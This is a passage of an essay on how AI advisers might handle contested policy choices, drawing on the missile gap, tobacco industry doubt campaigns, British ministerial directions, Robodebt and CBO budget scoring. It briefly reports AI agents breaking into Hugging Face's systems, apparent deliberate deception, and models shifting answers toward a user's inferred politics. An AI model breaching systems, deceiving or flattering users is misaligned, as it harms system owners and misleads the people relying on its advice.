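| What does delay cost? | Open as to size; a matter of values as to who should bear it | Estimates, with the winners and losers named |
| How much should security count against safety? | Values | Reticence or equal treatment |

Published assessments of the lead of American models varied widely during 2026. In April the US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), found that DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, lagged the frontier by about eight months. In July another Chinese company, Moonshot, presented Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead had collapsed. By October the performance gap was around 3 percent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-owned China Daily. In late November Ahmed (2026),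 in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months.

These figures conflict less than they seem to. A lag in months and a difference in scores measure different things, and a 3 percent difference could take a long time to close if the scores are near the top of the scale. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in one ranking of text models, but Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4.8 as its flagship in June. An adviser who quoted only one of the four reports could make a race look nearly lost or safely won, depending on which report they chose.

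Computing capacity is easier to measure. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centres for the research group Epoch AI. They used the number of cooling units visible in satellite images to calculate that four buildings could power 286 megawatts of computing equipment. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside the three buildings already running. They put the combined capacity of those chips at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used American AI chip. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

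The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2, so the exact figure is uncertain but Colossus 2 is clearly larger. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) describes a site that uses only Chinese chips and has more than three times Horinger's power, but Cottier and Bye's search found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The two accounts may be compatible, since Z.ai had switched on only part of its site and power is a poor guide to computing capacity when chips differ in efficiency. Even a few more large sites would leave a wide gap at the national level. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much computing capacity as Nvidia.

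A separate dispute concerns how China's models stay close with so much less hardware. One explanation is distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found the practice in mainstream industrial use, so only its importance is in dispute. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, quotes a US official who says Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms and data. None of them gives a figure, and the documents can't show how much each factor contributed.

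In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that a principal should ask how large the gap would be if the US slowed down, rather than how large it is now. They divide Chinese capability into a home-grown part and a part derived from the US, which includes distillation and smuggled chips. If the derived part is large, a US slowdown would give Chinese developers less to copy, so they might catch up with existing American models but would struggle to pass them. If the home-grown part is large, China would keep going at nearly its old speed. Washington's view that Chinese developers rely on distillation is therefore hard to reconcile with President Trump's argument that slowing down would let China take the lead, and a good adviser would tell the president so.

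Public statements are weak evidence of whether China would slow down too. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that during the September dispute over pacing, Beijing dismissed the calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". However, governments often talk this way before they negotiate. China may also have a different goal. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at most intellectual work.

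The precedents are mixed. Andrew Lensen, an AI lecturer interviewed in *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026), contrasts the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer, with the Paris Agreement, whose 1.5-degree target the world missed. He thinks the first succeeded because a clear alternative existed and acting was much cheaper. An adviser should give separate probabilities for what China would do if the US slowed alone, proposed a deal that both could verify, or sped up, because a single forecast would hide the principal's own influence on the result.

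Experts disagree less about the present state of AI control than about its future. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* describes a September panel where three Stanford researchers discussed the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems. Diyi Yang said that hundreds of agents had worked together over an extended period, which showed how little researchers understand about collective AI behaviour. Rob Reich worried more about what looked like deliberate deception. It is close to settled that the science is immature, but whether it will mature in time is an open question. An adviser shouldn't disguise the lack of evidence by writing a confident paragraph for each side.

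The harms of delay, such as medicines arriving later and a smaller lead over rivals, are hard to estimate. The benefits are just as uncertain. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, but this depends on how quickly safety research would progress in that time. Even an exact estimate would not settle whether a patient who needs a drug this year should wait so that everyone faces a smaller risk later.

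The last part is how to weigh security, meaning protection against the rival, and safety, meaning protection against the AI itself. Suppose everyone accepted the following invented figures. If the US races, there is a 6% chance that people lose control of an AI system and a 10% chance that the rival gains a dangerous lead. If it slows down, the chances are 3% and 20%. Let L be how bad losing control would be and R how bad the rival's lead would be. Slowing down is the better choice if

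0.03L + 0.20R < 0.06L + 0.10R

which simplifies to L > 3.3R. The adviser can report that threshold without taking a side. Whether losing control would be more than 3.3 times as bad as a rival's lead is for the principal to judge, and for that judgement reticence makes sense.

### The missile gap

American politicians have based arguments about a race on a disputed fact before. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. A month later the Gaither committee, which advised President Eisenhower, warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. In August 1958 US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets had the technical and industrial capability to field 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 a year or two later. In the public debate,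 people treated this estimate of capability as a forecast of what the Soviets would build.

Senator John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev supported the claim by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Air Force intelligence estimated more Soviet missiles than the Army and Navy did, and the Air Force stood to receive most of the new American missiles. President Eisenhower was sceptical, partly because U-2 spy planes had found little sign of Soviet deployment, but he didn't want to reveal the flights. They had also covered only part of the country, so a hidden force remained possible.

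Satellite photographs showed that the United States, not the Soviet Union, was ahead in missiles. The first successful mission of the Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. In September 1961 US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and historians now usually put the true number at about four. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters that February that no gap existed. The administration expanded its missile forces anyway, and by 1967 the US had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos. The false estimate wasn't the only reason, but it had made a large build-up much easier to justify.

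The size of the Soviet force was an open fact in 1958 by the epistemic test. Equal space for "gap" and "no gap" would have served Eisenhower poorly. He needed a wide range, a warning that the high figures described factory capacity, and advice on which photographs would narrow the range. An AI model trained on newspapers from the time would probably have believed in the gap, because the best evidence against it was secret. The same could happen with China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a public count of the country's AI chips, and its authors hope that the US government secretly has a credible estimate. An adviser without access to such an estimate should tell the principal that it may exist.

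### Taking "should we automate?" apart

Questions about automation divide in a similar way, although a principal can often settle the open facts, such as the effect on productivity, with a trial. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15%, with the largest gains among beginners. Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, found that 16 expert programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Today's models are far stronger, so neither number is a good forecast. The programmers also believed AI had made them 20% faster, a finding that may stay relevant for longer, so a ministry shouldn't rely on its staff's impressions.

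Error rates vary by task. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported breast screening found 29% more cancers than standard screening, with a similar rate of false alarms and 44% less reading work for radiologists. This is strong evidence about mammograms, but it has almost no bearing on disability claims. The minister's own trial on 10,000 old claims is more relevant. Its results are settled facts about those claims, but not about next year's.

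Evidence on loss of skill is thinner. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may explain the fall. An adviser should call loss of skill plausible and give it a probability. Whether claimants are entitled to a human decision-maker remains a question of values.

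### How to manufacture a dispute

All this assumes that disputes arise honestly. By late 1953 several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and experimenters had produced tumours in mice by painting them with cigarette tar. That December the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. In January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. In it they told readers that the authorities did not agree on the cause of lung cancer, and announced a research committee that the industry would fund.

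The companies needed only to keep the safety of cigarettes in question, not to prove it. They paid for research into other possible causes, publicised scientists who had doubts and pressed journalists to report both sides. The campaign continued after the US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men. In a 1969 internal memo, the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that "Doubt is our product" and called doubt "the means of establishing a controversy".

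This strategy works under the behavioural test, because anyone who can pay for disagreement can make a question count as contested. A balance rule based on the test would have required advisers to give the industry's doubts equal space. AI models may be especially vulnerable, because they learn from enormous amounts of text and interested parties can now produce text very cheaply. A model that treats the volume of argument as a sign of real disagreement would be easy to fool.

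The AI industry has an obvious motive to keep the dangers of its products in doubt, but some people suspect it of exaggerating them. Lensen advises some scepticism because technology companies may be promoting fears of extinction as marketing, or to keep out new competitors. Either accusation could be true of some companies, but whether people can control stronger systems is a separate question. The case against the tobacco companies is so strong because their own documents show what they were doing. Without such documents, an adviser can ask each side what evidence would change its mind. Cottier and Bye's estimate would change if somebody showed that Horinger held different chips, whereas the tobacco companies kept asking for more research and never accepted any result as enough.

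### Who decides what is contested

Dearden noticed that serious people can disagree about whether a question is controversial. He asked whether the answer should then depend on who could enforce a view, on a vote or on experts, and didn't choose. He found it reassuring that nobody disputes the status of many controversial questions. Everybody recognises "should we race?" as controversial, but there is much less agreement about whether the narrower questions within it are, and a neutrality rule has to cover those.

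A developer is a poor judge of which questions are contested, because it could classify the drawbacks of its own product as disputed. Governments can enforce a classification, but they are often competing in the race themselves, and the Air Force's estimates show what can happen when an agency's budget depends on the answer. A poll would repeat the behavioural test.

Of Dearden's three options, experts are the best for questions of fact. Anders and Shudak propose that an issue is controversial when the authoritative experts in the relevant fields cannot agree. By 1964, this test would have correctly treated the harm from smoking as settled. According to a post on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, the philosopher Emily Robertson distinguishes disputes among experts from disputes between experts and a large part of the public. The tobacco industry was still presenting smoking as a dispute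 among experts after it had become one between experts and the public.

Many of the people who know most about frontier AI models work for the companies that build them. An independent panel, such as the one behind the International AI Safety Report, reduces this conflict of interest, though its members may not see the companies' internal results. Experts also have no special authority on questions of value, which a neutrality rule should treat as contested unless the law has settled them.

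The most workable arrangement is probably for an independent body to classify each factual part separately, publish its reasons and say what evidence would change each classification. It would have to work quickly. If it had certified an eight-month American lead in April 2026, it would have had to reopen the question in July, when Kimi K3 appeared.

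## Impartial service: how civil servants advise on disputed choices

British civil servants regularly advise on contested choices under rules that govern how they behave, and nobody classifies the questions for them first. The UK Government's *Civil Service code* (2015) lists four values. Integrity means putting the obligations of public service above personal interests. Honesty means being truthful and open, so officials must not knowingly mislead ministers or Parliament. Objectivity means basing advice on rigorous analysis, without ignoring "inconvenient facts". Impartiality means acting solely on the merits of the case and "serving equally well governments of different political persuasions".

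The *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* gives the Code its legal basis. It requires the Minister for the Civil Service, by convention the prime minister, to publish a code, which must at least require officials to assist the government of the day "whatever its political complexion" and to do so in line with all four values. The Institute for Government's *Civil Service Code*, a think tank's guide, explains that only an act of Parliament can change this minimum, although ministers can add other rules without a vote. Special advisers, who are ministers' political appointees, are exempt from objectivity and impartiality, so ministers can also get partisan advice from people who are openly partisan.

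Of the six senses of neutrality, the Code's impartiality is closest to independence. It doesn't require reticence or equal treatment. An official who thinks the disability benefits system is a mistake can tell the minister so and recommend against it. Officials would breach the Code by leaving out the 15% error rate on mental illness claims to keep the minister happy, or by letting their own party politics determine their advice. Budget scorekeepers work under a stricter rule and make no recommendations.

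Civil servants can serve every government equally well while giving different governments different recommendations. The UK Government's *Protection of the UK's national security through public procurement* treats the relative value of a government's objectives as a matter of political judgement, on which officials should advise using their knowledge of ministers' priorities. Suppose one minister cares most about shorter waits and another about a claimant's right to a human decision-maker. An impartial official should give both the same error rates, but could recommend automation to only one of them. Similarly, when testers change who is asking an AI model for advice, a different forecast means something is wrong, but a different recommendation may only reflect the user's goals.

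Once the minister has decided, officials must carry out the decision, and the Code forbids them to frustrate it by doing nothing. An official who believes an instruction breaches the Code can complain to the department and then to the Civil Service Commission, an independent body. The Institute for Government notes that the commission can rule on a breach but cannot dismiss or fine anyone. An official whose complaint fails and who still can't accept the instruction has to resign.

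### The ministerial direction

When the argument is about public money, officials have a more formal way to object. The top official in a British department, the permanent secretary, is usually also its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending. The accounting officer checks significant plans against four tests in the Treasury's rulebook, *Managing Public Money*, and raises any failure with the minister, who may fix the plan or drop it. If the minister does neither, according to the UK Government's *Ministerial Directions*, the accounting officer asks for a formal written instruction, called a ministerial direction, and proceeds once the minister has given it.

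Since 2011 the government's default has been to publish these directions. If one has to stay confidential, the accounting officer shows it to the chairs of two parliamentary committees, according to a Treasury answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary questions. The public doesn't learn how many are kept confidential. In March 2026 a Treasury minister declined to say whether the government had issued any since July 2024 (Parallel Parliament, *Ministerial Powers*, 2026).

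British Steel is a recent example. In March 2025 its Chinese owner, Jingye, reported losses of £700,000 a day and announced plans to close the UK's last two working blast furnaces, at Scunthorpe. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026), officials told ministers on 28 March that there was "no affordable solution to maintain steel-making at Scunthorpe" and recommended helping the local area cope with the job losses. Three days later their department learned that orders for raw materials were falling through. A furnace that runs out of materials and cools is very hard to restart, so ministers decided to take control of the site. Parliament passed an emergency law on Saturday 12 April.

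Gareth Davies, the department's permanent secretary, wrote to the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, on the same day. In *British Steel*, Davies gave a result for each test.

| Test | What it asks | Result for British Steel |
|---|---|---|
| Regularity | Is the spending lawful and authorised? | Met, if the Treasury provided the budget |
| Propriety | Does it meet Parliament's standards for handling public money? | Met, because the accountancy firm EY would control the funds |
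| Feasibility | Can the department make the plan work? | Not met, because the supply of raw materials and the owner's next moves were uncertain |
| Value for money | Is the plan worth what it costs? | Not met, because the department lacked full assurance about costs and revenues |

Davies agreed with the plan and promised to carry it out rapidly. He explained that two tests had failed for lack of evidence, and that he was not calling the plan unworkable or poor value. Reynolds (2025) replied within hours in *Maintaining operation of British Steel's blast furnaces*, formally directing him to intervene. The government published both letters on 29 April.

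By the end of January 2026 the department had spent £377 million, and the National Audit Office calculated that at that rate the total could pass £1.5 billion in 2028. Before the crisis, a government unit had estimated that closure could reduce local output by up to £802 million over five years and eliminate up to 10,000 jobs. The auditors didn't judge whether the intervention was worth the money.

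The procedure made it clear that Reynolds, not Davies, was responsible for taking the risk, but it was less good at showing the public what officials thought. The department told the auditors that in late March it had seen no strong value-for-money case for intervening, but Davies mentioned only missing evidence in his letter. He may have had good reason to be milder, since by 12 April the alternative was a sudden shutdown. But the public learned about the advice of 28 March only when the auditors reported, almost a year later.

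Ministerial directions are rare; Civil Service World once counted 54 in two decades. It also quoted Peter Riddell, then head of the Institute for Government, on how they protect officials who must later face a parliamentary committee. The threat of a direction may matter more than the direction itself. Durrant writes in *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit* that ministers normally look for another option after officials warn them about value or feasibility.

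### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a warning about automation never reaches the people making the decision. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI, to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, took each person's annual income from tax records and divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. If this average was higher than the income the person had reported for a fortnight, the system inferred under-reporting. The department then demanded repayment unless the person could prove otherwise, sometimes for income from as far back as 2010–11.

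The method fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her tax record would show $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. The system would infer $1,000 of unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing.

The government raised an estimated $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a royal commission. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost $752 million, often through private debt collectors.

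Some officials saw problems early. Macdonald (2023) recounts in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in Human Services, objected in 2014 that nobody had tested the proposal with policy or legal experts. That November, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation". LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports that the royal commission found no evidence that the department passed this advice to Human Services at the time. In January and February 2015, Social Services did raise the need for a change in the law.

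The objection was then dropped from the proposal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a general manager in Human Services, had intentionally misled two Social Services officials by telling them that the scheme would not use averaging. The paper that went to the cabinet's spending committee in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. The scheme was one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio in that budget, and the committee approved it.

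A second chance came in January 2017, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began to examine the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official in Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman about the scheme's legality. The Ombudsman concluded that April that the scheme complied with the law, and Human Services resumed it after a pause. The law firm Clayton Utz also wrote an opinion, but officials left it in draft. Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* says that the head of Social Services reported learning of the opinion only in November 2019. By then the Solicitor-General had advised that parts of the averaging process broke the law. The government later cancelled the debts based on averaging and repaid what it had collected.

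The royal commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It found that the scheme had been flawed from the outset, often produced wrong results and did not calculate income by the method in social security law. Holmes criticised the departments' own lawyers for a "remarkably passive approach" to giving legal advice. She also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which in 2026 found corrupt conduct by Withnell and Wilson but not by the other four.

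One of those four was Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. The royal commission had found that he wanted a way to run the scheme without changing the law, and that this led some officials to find a dishonest one. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted his sworn evidence that he never said he wanted this. If the Anti-Corruption Commission is right, officials may have distorted the proposal to suit a preference their minister hadn't expressed. AI models do something similar when they infer a user's opinion from a political label and shift their answers towards it.

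The National Anti-Corruption Commission also blamed a rushed timetable, unreasonable pressure on staff and "profound ignorance" of social security law in the branch that designed the scheme. It concluded that competent independent legal advice would very likely have stopped the cabinet from approving the scheme without a change in the law. A paper giving equal space to supporters and critics of automation would not have had the same effect, because it could still have omitted the one decisive fact the ministers were missing.

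The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) makes 57 recommendations. Several would make legal warnings harder to overlook. Each new budget proposal should state whether it needs a change in the law, and any legal advice on that question should go to ministers with it. Officials should have draft legal advice finalised within three months of receiving it, or record why it was not. On automation, the Commission recommended a clear route for people to challenge decisions, plain explanations of how the system works, and access to its rules and algorithms for independent experts. It also asked the government to consider a body with power to audit automated decisions. The Australian Government, which counted 56 recommendations, accepted them all outright or in principle. By February 2026 it had put the rules on budget proposals into effect, according to the National Anti-Corruption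 Commission. It was still working on a few of the recommendations about government lawyers, a group that includes the three-month limit.

A British-style ministerial direction might not have saved the cabinet in 2015. The accounting officer would have had to certify that the scheme was lawful, but would have relied on the same paperwork that misled the ministers. The procedure exposes a disagreement between an official and a minister, but it does little when a more junior official hides the problem from both.

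### Reckless principals

Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, compares Claude's role to that of a civil servant, among others. The comparison is attractive because a civil servant can give candid advice and still obey the final decision, as happened at Scunthorpe. But an adviser in this role also helps a reckless principal as readily as a careful one.

In *Bureaucracy and Distrust*, the legal scholar Ben Yong (2026) considers how British officials would respond to a populist government that set out to weaken democratic institutions. He predicts "responsiveness and eventual capitulation", because an official's primary duty is to support ministers. He begins with an apparent counterexample from 2019, when Boris Johnson and his adviser Dominic Cummings discussed ignoring a law that could oblige Johnson to ask the European Union for a Brexit delay. They mused about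 barricading themselves in Downing Street, but dropped the idea after Helen MacNamara, a senior official, warned them that the police would not be working for them. But Yong also points out how far officials had gone to defend Johnson's suspension of Parliament that year.

British ministers have since claimed more freedom to take legal risks. In the UK Government's *The Simplification and Agency of Government* (2026), three senior ministers told their colleagues that it can be right to act at high legal risk if a "tenable legal argument" exists. This is compatible with candid advice, since ministers must know about a risk to accept it. The ministers who approved Robodebt never had that choice. However, a lawyer who knows the minister needs only a tenable argument may feel pressure to find one. The royal commission found that pressure on a government lawyer influenced an incorrect opinion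 about Robodebt in 2017.

One reply is that it would be worse for an AI adviser to help only the principals it considered careful, because its developer would then in effect be deciding which elected governments deserve good advice. Impartial officials must still obey the law and may not deceive Parliament for a minister, and a developer could hold a model to the same limits. Candid warnings also change some decisions, as Durrant observes and as MacNamara showed.

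These replies work best when a mistake is reversible. Auditors could report on Scunthorpe while the government still had time to change course. If a government raced a rival and lost control of an AI system, the harm might come long before any audit. Serving rivals equally well could also speed them both up, because an AI model can advise two competing companies at the same time, whereas civil servants serve rival parties one after another.

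### Trust without tenure

People trust officials partly because of the institutions around them. An official has some job security, may belong to a profession with its own standards, and can lose a career over bad advice. An AI model has none of these safeguards, and a rule requiring it to behave like a civil servant would not supply them.

The safeguards are weaker than they look, though. Tenure does not guarantee protection. Green's *The forced removals of senior civil servants* discusses four recent departures in Britain. The Robodebt lawyers were passive despite their professional duties. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found two officials corrupt, but both had already retired, and it judged the admissible evidence too weak to refer either to prosecutors.

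A contract could do some of what tenure does. A model has no salary to lose, but its developer can retrain it to keep customers who are annoyed by its advice. A ministry could require the developer to announce every change to the model, and then ask the new version the old questions to check whether its warnings had softened. An outside auditor could take over part of a professional body's work. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme needed, by its own figures, 303 hours of hearings and more than 958,000 documents to reconstruct what officials had known and told each other. If a ministry keeps full records and the developer keeps the old model, an auditor can ask the model the same question again with one detail changed, which the commission could not do with officials such as Withnell.

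Personal accountability is harder to replace, because a model has no career to lose and no reputation at stake when it explains itself to a committee. A named official would have to answer for using the advice, and the developer for defects it knew about and didn't disclose. This works only if the official has the time and skill to disagree with the model, since the city council whose staff approved nearly every draft also had names on all its decisions.

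### A written direction for an AI adviser

Suppose the minister tells the AI adviser to prepare the benefits system for all disability claims. The adviser would check the plan against tests the ministry had set in advance. On regularity, it might report that it could find no law allowing a machine to refuse a claim, and ask for an independent lawyer's opinion. On feasibility, it might report that the trial covered only old claims. On value for money, it would point out that the error rate would be 6.2% if human assessors kept handling mental illness claims, compared with 7% under the minister's plan.

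Propriety would require the AI adviser to declare that its developer sells the system. British officials already have a way to handle such conflicts. When Chris Wormald stepped down as head of the civil service in February 2026, Catherine Little, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, had to consider his severance payment. She had a conflict of interest because Wormald's post included managing permanent secretaries, and she couldn't tell whether the payment was good value. For both reasons, Little (2026) asked the prime minister for a direction, which Starmer (2026) gave the same day. An AI adviser with a similar conflict should pass the judgement to a person who doesn't have that conflict.

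If the minister still wanted to go ahead, the adviser would ask for a written instruction with reasons before starting work. The minister would have to sign it personally, so that a junior official couldn't approve the plan by typing "continue". The adviser would then do the work properly and without deliberate delay, and the ministry would send the whole exchange to the national auditor and publish it. If the lawyer found the plan unlawful, a signature should not be enough, and the minister would have to drop the plan or ask Parliament to change the law. Australian ministers would have faced that choice in 2015 if someone had told them their plan was unlawful.

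The procedure would have to stay rare, because a model that advises thousands of officials could produce 54 requests in a morning, and people would soon sign them without much thought. The ministry could reserve it for plans that affect many people, cost a lot or would be hard to undo.

For decisions about racing, publishing afterwards may be too late. The request could go to the chairs of the relevant parliamentary committees before the adviser starts work, in confidence if necessary. Supporters of racing would object to the delay, but it could be short, since Davies and Reynolds completed their exchange in a day. A private company doesn't answer to Parliament, so it would send the request to its board, or to a regulator if most of the danger falls on people outside the company.

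## Estimates without recommendations: budget scorekeepers and scientific panels

Unlike British officials, who may tell a minister which option to choose, analysts at the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) may not make recommendations to Congress. They only estimate what a bill would do to the federal budget. In the terms used for AI advisers, they are reticent about recommendations and try to be calibrated about forecasts.

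Congress created the Congressional Budget Office because it wanted budget figures that didn't come from the president. Richard Nixon signed the law in July 1974, according to Time, and the office opened the following February under the economist Alice Rivlin. In Brookings' *40th Anniversary of the Congressional Budget Office*, Rivlin recalls deciding early on that her staff should present options and their costs "but never tell the Congress what to do". Government Executive's *How the Congressional Budget Office Won Over Lawmakers* (2015) reports that she considered this the most important decision of those years, because it let her and her successors defend the office for four decades. Lawmakers who dislike an estimate can still dispute the arithmetic, but they can't easily claim that the office campaigned against the bill.

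The law requires an estimate for nearly every bill that a full committee approves. The analysts start from a baseline, a ten-year projection of spending and revenue if current laws stay in place. The bill's "score" is how much it would change that baseline. CBO (2025) explains that the score is a single amount near the middle of the likely outcomes. For a 2023 railway safety bill that would have paid communities to clean up hazardous spills, the analysts used past records to predict about 80 spills a year at an average of $230,000 each, or about $18 million a year.

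Several safeguards support CBO's reputation. The office bars employees from having financial conflicts of interest, limits their political activity and reviews every product at several levels. It also publishes its methods so that outsiders can question them, and consults panels of outside advisers who must disclose their interests. However, First Branch Forecast's *The Congressional Budget Office and Disclosure of Conflicts of Interest* (2021) found that people had to visit the office and use a computer with no internet connection to read the advisers' disclosure forms.

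In its latest review of its own accuracy, CBO (2026) reports the average size of its errors, whether too high or too low, in forecasts made a few months before a budget year begins. The average is about 6% for revenue, 3% for spending and 1.1% of GDP for the deficit. The deficit error would be roughly $330 billion in an economy the size of America's in 2025. The errors show little bias in either direction. An older CBO evaluation found that the office had overestimated deficits for the coming budget year by an average of only 0.2% of GDP.

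Some of the error comes from the office's own rules. In January 2025 it projected $76 billion in customs duties for the year, and the government collected $195 billion. The analysts assumed that existing tariffs would continue, because they don't try to predict major policy changes. That rule keeps them from guessing about politics, but it also meant ignoring tariffs the incoming president had promised.

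These figures mostly test the baseline. A bill's score is harder to check because nobody can observe what would have happened without the bill, but researchers can check parts of it. Sherry Glied and colleagues, whom the economist Arnold Kling quotes on his blog, found that the office had overestimated enrolment in the insurance marketplaces created by the 2010 health law by 30%. They also found that it had underestimated enrolment in Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, by about 14%. The office still came closer than many other prominent forecasters.

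### One law, two baselines

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, shows how much a budget score depends on the choice of baseline. Many of the 2017 tax cuts were about to expire. The usual baseline follows current law, under which taxes would rise, so extending the cuts would cost the government money. Senate Republicans asked for a second estimate using a baseline that assumed the cuts would continue.

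The office's director, Swagel (2025), estimated in *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* that the tax section of the Senate bill would increase deficits by nearly $3.5 trillion over ten years on the first baseline and reduce them by $0.3 trillion on the second. Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* reports that the scores of the final law differ in the same way. American Action Forum's *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill* gives two more estimates by the office, one including interest on the extra debt and another assuming that Congress makes ten temporary measures permanent.

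| What the office scored | Assumptions | Effect on deficits, 2025–2034 |
|---|---|---|
| House bill | Current law | +$2.4 trillion |
| House bill | Current law, with effects on the economy | +$2.8 trillion |
| Final law | Current law | +$3.4 trillion |
| Final law | 2017 tax cuts continue anyway | −$0.4 trillion |
| Final law | Current law, with interest | +$4.1 trillion |
| Final law | Current law, with interest and ten temporary measures made permanent | +$5.0 trillion |

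The choice of baseline had legal consequences. The Senate used reconciliation, which lets a bill pass with a simple majority but restricts measures that raise deficits after the period the bill covers. The tax section raised those later deficits only when measured against the current-law baseline, not the current-policy one.

Current law is the better baseline here because Congress had made the 2017 tax cuts temporary, which kept their original score down. If extending them is then scored as free, the cost of the later years never appears in any score. Supporters of the second baseline could still say that a family whose tax rate stays the same hasn't received a tax cut, and the analysts were right to publish both results.

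The second row of the table comes from dynamic scoring, which includes a bill's effects on the economy. Including these effects raised the estimated cost of the House bill, although White House officials argued that growth would offset the law's cost. In the office's estimate, which Claremont McKenna College republishes, growth would reduce deficits by $85 billion, but the bill would also push up interest rates, adding $441 billion to the interest on existing debt.

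Dynamic scores involve more judgement than conventional ones. In a working paper on the final law, CBO (2026) gives the short-term effect in its simplest form as

ΔY = ΔD × m

Here ΔD is the law's direct effect on demand for goods and services, m is a multiplier for the knock-on effects, and ΔY is the resulting change in output. To find ΔD, the analysts assume that households unable to borrow or save spend every extra dollar in the year they get it, while other households spend two cents for each extra dollar of lifetime income. Their central value of m over the first year is 1.15, so an extra $100 billion of demand would add $115 billion to output, with a low estimate of $38 billion and a high one of $190 billion. Over two years the central estimate falls to $50 billion, partly because the central bank would probably respond. The analysts also had to choose how quickly to move from this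 short-term model to a long-term one, and they sensibly gave the short-term model a weight of 75% in 2027, 50% in 2028 and 25% in 2029.

Scores also depend on the time window. The office estimated that expanded federal support for preschool would cost $109 billion over a decade. The children wouldn't start earning wages and paying taxes until after that decade, so the score left out any gain from their higher earnings. Sarin (2026), in *Broken Budgeting*, argues that scoring can therefore be "neutral in its inputs without being neutral in its outputs", and that it systematically works against long-term public investment. Sarin blames the rules that Congress set, not the analysts. Sarin worked in the Treasury under President Biden and wants more such investment, but the point about the window doesn't depend on one's view of preschool.

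### "Ranges are for cattle"

The economist Charles Manski has a more basic objection to the office reporting a single number at all. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2011) argues that analysts can always reach stronger conclusions by making stronger assumptions, but those conclusions are less credible. He uses "incredible certitude" to describe exact predictions that rest on assumptions too shaky to support them.

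Manski's main example is the 2010 health law. That March the office's director, Douglas Elmendorf, told the Speaker of the House that it would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. His 25-page letter expressed no uncertainty about this figure, and newspapers largely reported it as fact. For the following decade, however, Elmendorf gave only a "broad range", and a day later he told a congressman that detailed projections so far ahead would not be meaningful. Manski points out that the first ten years are uncertain too. A former director, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, made different assumptions and calculated, also without giving a range, that the law would increase deficits by $562 billion, a difference of $700 billion.

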